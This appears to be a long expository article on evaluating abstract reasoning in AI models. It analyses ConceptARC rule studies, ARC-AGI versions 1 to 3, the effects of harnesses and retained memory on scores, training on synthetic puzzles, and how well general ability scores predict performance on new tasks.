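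GPT-5.2 therefore kept most of its ability, but some of it depended on the digits. Beger and colleagues attribute this dependence to training on ARC-AGI puzzles in their usual format. GPT-4's results on the digit grids offer some support, since it had probably never practised on them and replacing their digits with symbols hardly affected it. But long grids of punctuation may just be harder for a model to read.

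### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A more direct approach is to ask for the rule along with the answer. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC-AGI format that are meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers tested three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received the puzzles once as digits and once as images, and had to give the rule and the finished grid.

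The researchers sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted all the examples, and wrong rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two. This rule fitted the examples even though the numbers were arbitrary labels, but it gave a wrong answer in the test. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That worked because the shapes on top hid parts of the bottom one, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible.

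The table gives the results for models that could also run code, next to those of people, who saw only images.

| | Right answers, text | Right answers, images | Intended rules, images | Share of right text answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
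| People | – | 73.0% | – | 7.3% (images) |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but it gave an unintended or wrong rule for more than a quarter of its right answers. People did so for about 7 per cent of theirs, or 9 per cent excluding the many human rules that were too unclear to classify.

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy underestimated their abstract reasoning. This was partly because they misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. On image puzzles, o3 gave the intended rule with 28 per cent of its wrong answers, Gemini with 20 per cent and Claude with 11 per cent. With text, the figures were 9, 6 and 30 per cent respectively. Claude's figure for text may be high partly because some correct grids were marked wrong for their format. Accepting other formats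 would have raised its text score from 55 to 59 per cent.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people never saw the digits and so could not have been misled by them. A stated rule also doesn't prove how a model found its answer. The rule matched the model's grid in more than 90 per cent of cases, but the model could have worked out the grid first and then described it. The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran some of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only slightly more than half of cases.

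### One rule, many uses

Someone who understands a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly and in different ways. Two studies from 2026 test this.

For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and used it to make 1,600 new ones. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the freely available models they tested, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It solved all ten grids in only 23 per cent of the puzzles, some but not all in 70 per cent, and none in 7 per cent. If it had either understood each rule perfectly or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten in about 63 per cent of the puzzles and none in the rest.

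A mixed result can mean that the model used a rule that works only for some grids, or that it used the right rule but made mistakes applying it. Mondorf and colleagues did not test people on these puzzles, so it is unclear how many such mistakes a careful person would make.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and tested five uses of each rule:

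- writing a program that carries it out
- judging whether five pairs of grids follow it
- inventing a new example
- repairing a faulty example
- working backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The five models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on 21 to 58 per cent. They passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles.

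Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. To separate this effect from a real lack of understanding, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2 per cent of trials with five repeats of the same kind of test. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from ordinary inconsistency between attempts, and only a few from being unable to transfer the rule to a new use.

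Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer agreed with the program only 21 per cent of the time. But a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, so this figure is weak evidence for the claim. It would be more useful to know how often a model with a correct program fails the other tests, and how often a person does. The models also took each test in a new session, without seeing the program they had written.

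The five tests do show differences between models that ordinary accuracy does not. MiniMax M2.5 solved 73 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way and Kimi K2.5 solved only 63 per cent, but Kimi passed all five tests nearly twice as often (39 against 21 per cent).

### Tests from neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists use simple tasks to find out which mental ability a patient has lost. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted Raven's matrices and two of these tasks for language models, in a set called NeuroCognition.

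In the spatial working memory test, a token lies hidden in one of eight boxes, and the player opens one box at a time. Once the player finds it, a new token appears in a box that has not yet held one. The score is the share of tokens found, with a penalty for pointless moves such as reopening a box known to be empty. The hard version has twelve boxes and two kinds of token. People find the test difficult mainly because they forget which boxes they have opened. Eleven people averaged 0.90, and 0.98 when they could see a list of their earlier moves.

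The models always had this list, so they did not have to remember anything. The strongest models did well when the boxes were described in text but had trouble with images. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 with the same information added as text. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easy image version but averaged 0.79 on the hard one, with large differences between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easy version.

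The other task is the card-sorting test that Hendrycks and colleagues also use, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The models did best on this test, and many scored in the human range. On the image version, the weaker models made most of their mistakes after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out.

A person who scores low on the memory test has therefore probably forgotten something, while a model that scores low has probably misread an image or misused information available to it. A neuropsychologist who interpreted the model's score like a person's would misdiagnose the problem.

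### Does the method matter?

One could reply that the method doesn't matter as long as the answers are right. People trust calculators even though they don't do sums the way children do. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence also counts only success. An unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one, because the examples in a puzzle never settle the rule completely. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8 does not rule out 58 as the next number. Beger and colleagues agree that unfamiliar methods can be an advantage in science, such as in finding patterns in protein sequences.

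This is a good argument if the answers really do generalise, and the ConceptARC data offer a way to check. Combining the published shares of right and wrong answers gives the accuracy of each model on text puzzles for each kind of rule:

| | Accuracy with an intended rule | Accuracy with an unintended rule that fits the examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

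The first column is high almost by definition, because anyone who applies the intended rule correctly gets the intended answer. The unintended rules in the second column matter more. They fit every example but gave the right answer to the next grid only about half the time or less. The puzzles where they were used may also have been harder. Even so, knowing the rule helped predict which successes would not carry over to a new grid.

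So the method matters mainly as evidence of how a model will do on problems outside the test. If a model kept succeeding however testers varied the problems, it would be odd to deny that it could reason abstractly, even if its method were completely unlike a person's. That difference might still be a practical disadvantage, since people would find it harder to check the model's reasoning or foresee its mistakes.

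Several checks can help distinguish a general method from a shortcut. The simplest is to change something that should not matter, such as the symbols or the position of the blank. People need to take the altered version too, in case it is harder. If only the model's score falls, testers can remove the unrelated difficulty they suspect is responsible, as Webb and colleagues did with counting, and see whether the score recovers.

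Testers can also apply a model's stated rule to new problems. If the rule predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes, it probably describes what the model is doing. For instance, they could make a ConceptARC problem with a stack whose bottom shape is the most densely filled, so that Claude's rule and the intended one give different answers.

Error patterns are a third source of evidence. Webb and colleagues found that 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors on the altered letter strings followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39 per cent among people in Lewis and Mitchell's data. This suggests that GPT-4 and people sometimes make similar mistakes. In the NeuroCognition data, Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the memory and card-sorting tests were hardest for people and for models. The order of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human order about as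 well as people matched one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models showed no agreement or tended towards the opposite order. There were only ten versions to compare, but a human scale is clearly a poor fit for a model that does worse on the versions people find easier.

Researchers can also look for abstraction in a model's internal activity. Mondorf and colleagues recorded this activity in Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when the puzzles looked quite different. In 73 per cent of comparisons, the activity for a puzzle was closer to that for another puzzle with the same operation than to that for one with a different operation. Chance would give 50 per cent. This suggests that the model represents the operation itself, but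 does not show that it uses this representation to find the answer. The researchers propose testing this by changing the activity directly. If pushing it towards the pattern for recolouring made the model recolour objects that it would otherwise have moved, the abstraction would be part of how the model solves the puzzle.

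## Can a reasoning test resist training and software aimed at it?

Swapping the symbols in a puzzle can expose a shortcut in an existing model, but developers know the test by the time they build the next model. The ARC-AGI series is the longest-running attempt to write reasoning tests that developers cannot prepare for. Its makers have replaced the test twice since 2019, and each version has stayed difficult for less time than the one before.

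### Three versions in seven years

The table lists the main scores on hidden tasks. The competition results up to 2025 are in *ARC-AGI-3*, and those of December 2026 come from a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Most of the scores for commercial models are in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Version | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | about 20% | Competition winner |
| 2024 | 1 | 53.5% | Competition entry |
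| December 2024 | 1 | 75.7% | OpenAI's o3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 24% | Competition winner |
| July 2026 | 2 | 92.5% | GPT-5.6 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 91.25% | Competition winner |
| March 2026 | 3 | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | 3 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 | 3 | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| December 2026 | 3 | 72.56% | Competition winner |

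The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted all the examples, which takes a lot of computation but very little insight. In its review of the 2024 competition, ARC Prize conceded that this kind of method can solve a large fraction of the first version's puzzles, so solving those puzzles is weak evidence of general intelligence.

Language models' scores rose little for years, although developers made the models vastly larger. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet put GPT-3 at 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5 per cent in 2024. Test-time training, which briefly trains the model on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve, brought the score to 53.5 per cent. Then OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent within ARC Prize's spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained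 o3 on the public training puzzles, but Chollet still called the result surprising and important because no earlier GPT model had adapted to new tasks in this way.

The second version brought scores down again by making the rules harder to work out. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, trained a small model on synthetic puzzles and then on the examples in each test puzzle. The model scored 24 per cent, and ARC Prize put the cost at 20 cents a puzzle. A year later four teams passed 85 per cent, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won in 2024 or 2025.

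No system passed 85 per cent on the first version for about five years. Passing that mark took less than 15 months on the second version and just over five months on the third. The old versions also stop separating the strongest models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results have the same score on version 1, 98.5 per cent. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who attempted that version's private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

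The third version looked much tougher at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported that both models still scored below half a per cent. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on version 2 and 7.8 per cent on version 3. Perhaps developers had trained their models for the older puzzles, or perhaps exploring a game without instructions takes abilities that the puzzles never tested. The testers' own software may also have lowered the model's score on version 3.

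### Practising for the unfamiliar

Chollet's precaution of making puzzles by hand worked until language models could write puzzles themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper describes a simple way to exploit this ability. A developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, checks its work, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process with the improved model. Each puzzle has one exact answer, so the checking can be automated and the loop can run to millions of puzzles.

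*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) generates new puzzles on a small scale using RE-ARC, a set of 400 programs that each produce fresh examples of the rule behind one public training puzzle. The researchers took 80 checked examples from each program and grouped them in fours, with three to learn from and one to solve. This gave 20 new puzzles per rule, or 8,000 in all, and they used 6,360 of them to collect solutions for training. These puzzles only vary rules that were already public, so a model that also invents rules can produce a much wider range of puzzles.

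How many of a test's rules a developer can cover with generated training puzzles depends on how the rules are built. Suppose, for illustration, that every rule is a chain of three operations from a list of 50, which gives 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible rules. If a developer generates a million puzzles at random, each rule turns up eight times on average, and only about 40 rules never appear. A model trained on those puzzles would have practised nearly all the rules in the hidden test, even if the hidden puzzles themselves never leaked.

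Longer chains help for a while. Chaining four of the 50 operations gives 6.25 million rules, and a million random puzzles would cover only about 15 per cent of them, but the developer can generate more puzzles. If a hidden puzzle depends on a 51st operation, however, no amount of practice with the other 50 will cover that operation.

ARC Prize believes that developers' training has covered the first two versions in roughly this way, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers' prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or give the colour for each digit, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. Both match the official colour code.

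The model had clearly seen ARC-AGI material before, but this does not show that training on the puzzles had replaced reasoning. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and any model trained on the web has probably seen them. When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on version 1 but still solved about two thirds of the puzzles, so it did not rely entirely on the familiar format. But their check left the rules unchanged, so it could not detect whether a model had been trained on those rules.

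One way around the problem is to control what a system trains on. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on the benchmark's own puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles of version 1 and 7 per cent on version 2. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI is still a good test of learning from little data if one excludes large language models and systems trained on synthetic puzzles. Case and Danger go further and use no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public version 2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary computing on each.

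Comparisons like these fit Chollet's definition of intelligence better than a leaderboard of commercial models does, because everyone can see how much experience each system had. But they leave out the systems that most people want to compare, because the developers of those systems do not publish their training data.

The designers responded by making version 3's hidden games unlike the public ones and publishing far fewer tasks. Version 2 has 1,120 public puzzles and 240 hidden ones, whereas in version 3 the hidden games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one. GPT-6 Astra later completed nearly all the hidden games it was tested on, so it can't have relied only on strategies that fit the public ones.

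Companies could still prepare their models more broadly, such as by training them on thousands of invented grid games that don't copy any public game. It is unknown how much of the rise on version 3 came from this kind of practice, because ARC Prize does not control how companies train their models.

### One harness, two games

When version 3 launched, ARC Prize ruled out harnesses for official scores, apart from the simplest software that could pass the grids to the model. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and only its written reply carried over to the next move. ARC Prize reasoned that a person can walk into the testing centre and play without briefing or equipment, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same.

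A harness can score well without the ability being tested. To show this, ARC Prize published one that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying people's moves. Real harnesses are less blatant, but they may contain their designers' knowledge of which strategies work.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without this harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

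The harness helped with TR87, which was not one of the three games the Duke team had worked with, but failed to help with another new game. ARC Prize called this clear evidence that success with a purpose-built harness does not carry over to unseen games, but the two results don't fit that conclusion very well. A fairer reading is that searching old moves with code solves a problem that only some games have.

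The first result also means that a model can score zero on a game despite having nearly all the ability it requires. Opus 4.6 played TR87 in both runs, and the harness did not change the model's training or tell it the rules. ARC Prize accepted this point and concluded that neither the format of the games nor the model's ability to read the grids was the obstacle.

### What the model could remember

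OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) challenged the official set-up more directly. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the 7.8 per cent because GPT-5.6 Sol had done well elsewhere. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about whether, in any network that cannot be split by removing a single link, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. It had also finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended.

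When the researchers read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, they found that it kept having to work out the game again. The model reasons in private before it replies, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 screens fit. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of vc33, so the harness could delete the first screens of a level that long before the model finished it.

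OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much text.

So the official harness had hidden much of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but it does not fully explain the model's low score. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same measure. Even with its memory intact, a model that could settle a famous mathematical conjecture scored below that estimate on simple puzzle games. A profile of abilities describes this contrast better than a single score does.

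OpenAI's 38.3 per cent is weak evidence that its model beats Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent, because OpenAI used the public games and the official Opus 5 score comes from the harder hidden ones. The Decoder compared the two scores anyway and reported that OpenAI's model had won. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones. If the new settings had raised both scores by the same factor, a rough guess is that it would have scored about 22 per cent on the hidden games, less than Opus 5.

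Chollet welcomed OpenAI's work. He saw "a potential parity issue" in companies using different settings, but accepted it as long as they reported the settings and the cost clearly.

### Removing a handicap or fitting the test

ARC Prize then changed its policy, and since September 2026 it has reported two kinds of score. One comes from its Standard harness, which treats all models alike and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The other comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that each company built for its own model. ARC Prize's published results for GPT-6 Astra differ greatly between the two.

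| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affects the score. With the standard harness, it changes the score by up to 45 points, and the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the written reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking may move into the private part and be lost.

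The first row also suggests that preserving private reasoning explains only part of the adapter's effect. At this setting, the adapter raises the score by more than 60 points. If the model really does no private reasoning here, there is none to preserve, and most of that gain would have to come from keeping a better record of the game.

These figures are good evidence that the adapter removes a handicap. Every run with it cost less than the matching standard run, so the higher scores did not come from more computation. OpenAI also uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, so the adapter is not specific to puzzle games. The human players kept their memories between moves as well. Testing a person under the standard conditions would mean erasing their memory after every move and handing them their notes. The adapter is therefore the fairer choice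 for comparing machines with people.

There is still a case for the standard harness. A company that chooses its own settings can pick ones that suit the test, and two models are then no longer tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with the standard harness. Writing useful notes to oneself is a skill, and one would expect a very capable system to adapt when its memory is limited.

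The choice also changes the ranking. In the table below, the standard scores come from Faisal, except for GPT-6 Astra, where the source is ARC Prize's September post. The right-hand column gives the scores from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

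Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points on the standard scores but trails both OpenAI models on the listed scores. The listed scores hardly rank the models, because each of the 55 hidden games in this set is worth 1.8 points, and first and last place are less than a game and a half apart. The standard scores span 31 points, but some of that spread probably reflects how well each model takes notes rather than how well it learns games.

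Some harnesses do much more than preserve memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the 25 public games with this harness, compared with 13.3 per cent with the official harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings.

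Part of the last jump comes from the scoring method. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. A system that scores either 60 or 100 on each game, with equal probability, would average 80 in a single run but 90 if it could repeat every game where it scored 60 and keep the better result. A second attempt is also awkward in a test meant to measure how a player handles a game on first contact.

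Their method is more than a trick, since scientists also work by forming hypotheses and testing them. But the harness supplies that strategy, and the official test partly measures whether a model comes up with one unprompted. GPT-6 Astra apparently does, since it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans while playing with only its own notes. The ARC Prize Foundation had predicted something like this in its paper, which said that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would likely end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique, and companies later trained their models to do it.

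A harness can reasonably be considered general if, unchanged, it also helps with tasks its designers did not have in mind. Retained memory easily meets this standard, a file of recorded human moves does not meet it at all, and the Duke harness is somewhere in between, with one striking success and one failure on unseen games. Testers could settle many disputes by fixing the harness in advance and running it on both hidden games and an unrelated benchmark.

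The change of policy also affects comparisons of version 3 scores over time. The score of 0.5 per cent in March came from a model with almost no support, while the 100 per cent in November came from a model using its company's own memory features. With the standard harness, the best score in Faisal's report is 81.2 per cent, so about four fifths of the rise remains without those features. Better models explain that part, though some of them may be better because they were trained on similar games.

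### Open systems and the plan for a fourth version

The yearly competition has stricter rules. Entrants cannot use the internet during the evaluation, which rules out models such as GPT and Claude, and ARC Prize requires prizewinners to publish their methods. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains that in version 2, a system has 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve all 240 hidden puzzles. This allows an average of three minutes per puzzle, while people take about five.

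According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won this part of the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent. The four teams above 85 per cent shared a $150,000 bonus. Tufa Labs came second and won the version 3 competition with 72.56 per cent, but the $700,000 grand prize for that version remains unclaimed.

Entrants can tailor everything to the test, so these scores measure what preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on version 2 and 75.56 per cent on version 3 on the public leaderboards, which rank entries before the final results. For the version 2 puzzles, several agents independently write and test programs, and another reviews their answers. For the version 3 games, each agent tests a hypothesis with a few moves, then records in its files which rules it has confirmed and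 which it has ruled out. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the hardware and, for one entry in each competition, used a version trained further on recorded attempts. None of the training used the test games, and no single component was responsible for the result.

Without special preparation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a freely downloadable model from a Chinese company, scored 5.8 per cent on version 3 in ARC Prize's own tests. Tufa Labs, which also had to use a freely available model, scored more than twelve times as much. The ratio is only indicative because the hidden games and the models were different. But a gap that large suggests that a competition score reflects the whole system, including its designers' work, and is a poor estimate of the underlying model's general ability.

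More engineering does not always help, though. Tufa Labs also won an earlier round of the competition, with a harness called The Duck that lets the model write code and simply drops its oldest messages. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made the results worse, and that the gains came from better models and from showing them images. In December, ARC Prize gave its top paper prize to Alexis Fox, the first author of the Duke team's work, and her co-authors. Their paper describes giving a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and letting it search that record with code. This is much the same idea as the Duke harness, which ARC Prize had used nine months earlier to argue for excluding harnesses from the official leaderboard.

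ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test the "invention gap", the organisers' term for the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In its September post, ARC Prize said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and acknowledged that every game in version 3 has fixed rules and a fixed goal.

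A test of invention would be harder to score, and possibly harder to train for. Developers could mass-produce practice puzzles because a computer can check the answers. If nobody can write a program that recognises a new idea, developers can't train models this way, but testers have to rely on human judges, who are slow, expensive and liable to disagree. If ARC Prize does find an automatic way to score invention, developers will probably be able to build a similar scorer and use it to train their models.

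## Does a single score predict performance on new tasks?

The practical test of a measure of general ability is whether it predicts how a model will do at work that nobody has tested it on. A company that reads that a model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 probably wants to use the model for something other than grid puzzles. If the score doesn't predict performance on other tasks, it only summarises the model's results on those puzzles. Checking predictions against new tasks also exposes some kinds of gaming, because memorised answers to one test don't help on a different one.

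### How well g predicts job performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which became the standard figure. If both are normally distributed, the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker about 67 per cent of the time.

The figure depends heavily on a statistical correction. Employers can observe the job performance only of people they hired. If they hired people with high test scores, the workers' scores are bunched together, which makes the correlation among them misleadingly low. Researchers usually correct for this with

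$$r_c = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation among the workers and $u$ is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among workers. If $r$ is 0.25 and $u$ is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.36. But if the employer never used the test to hire anybody, the spread may be the same in both groups, and the right answer is still 0.25.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier reviews had often corrected for much more selection than had taken place. They estimated a correlation of 0.31 between mental ability and job performance, and found that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, were the best predictor. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) then found a correlation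 of only 0.22 in data from this century. At these correlations, the higher scorer of two people would be the better worker about 60 and 57 per cent of the time, respectively.

Critics called the revision premature and said it involved too many subjective decisions, such as leaving some correlations uncorrected. They have a point, because leaving a correlation uncorrected means assuming that $u$ is 1, which gives too low a figure if there was some selection. But even a correlation of 0.51 would leave about three quarters of the differences in job performance unexplained. So g is useful to employers, but it predicts job performance much less well than it predicts scores on other mental tests. Almost all the evidence about AI systems concerns predicting one test from another, which is probably the easier problem.

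### Forecasting benchmarks from other benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict stronger models' performance on a task using only the results of weaker ones. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks. The first component was roughly a weighted average of all eight and accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance.

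They then fitted an S-shaped curve for each task they wanted to predict. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)}}$$

where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the model's scores on the three components, each $\beta$ measures how much the task depends on that component, and $\alpha$ reflects how easy the task is.

Suppose two models both score 1 on the general component and 0 on the second, but one scores 1 on the programming component and the other −1. For a task with $\beta_1 = \beta_3 = 1$ and $\alpha = -0.5$, the formula predicts 82 per cent for the better programmer and 38 per cent for the other. A forecast from the general component alone would be the same for both models.

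Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 models that took no more computation to train than a small version of Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The tasks included some, such as unscrambling words, on which small models do little better than chance and larger ones seem to improve suddenly. The components predicted these improvements much better than training computation did. They also published forecasts in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them against 20 newer models that September.

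They made similar forecasts for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored close to the forecasts based on weaker models' results on one agent benchmark, and programming skill was especially important to the forecasts. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it covers only two predicted models.

The general component accounted for much of the variation in the scores, but Ruan and colleagues kept all three components because doing so gave the best forecasts in most of their experiments. Kearns's later comparison did not settle whether including model size improves predictions.

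This method forecasts how a new model will do on a task that other models have already tried. A company with its own task, however, usually knows the model's benchmark scores but has no results for the task. The company may also want to know which cases the model will get wrong, which a forecast of average accuracy doesn't show.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by describing the questions as well as the models. It introduces 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three example questions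 at each level. A separate rating accounts for lucky guesses.

For instance, one question links five groups, A to E, through four statements such as "no C are D", and asks what follows about A and E. The question might rate 4 for logical reasoning but 0 for understanding other minds.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models.

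A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which its chance of success is one half. To find that level, researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate as demand on the scale rises. At each level, they use only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale, so that failures are less likely to have another cause. Llama 3.1 405B's ability on the scale for knowledge of natural science was 4.3.

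Ability depends less on the mix of questions than an average does. Llama answered 62 per cent of the natural-science questions correctly and has an ability of 4.3. If the test contained hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, Llama's average would drop below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

The table compares a made-up model with a question like the one about A and E. The last column gives the chance of success if only that scale mattered, using the item response formula with a slope of 1 and the demand in place of the difficulty.

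| Scale | Model's ability | Question's demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 88% |

The average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so comparing the averages would give a 73 per cent chance of success. But the profile shows that the model will probably fail because its logic is too weak. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that combines the four chances using the same family of means as Fourati's measure, with $p$ at 0.25. Without the allowance for guessing, it gives 57 per cent here, which seems too high if the question can't be answered without logic.

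In their main method, they trained a standard prediction program for each language model, using the question ratings and which questions the model had answered correctly. The program then estimated the model's chance of success on new questions. This method did not require them to choose a formula.

### One rating against nineteen

AUROC measures how well these predictions separate the questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. It is how often the program gave a higher chance of success to the correctly answered question in a pair with one of each. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

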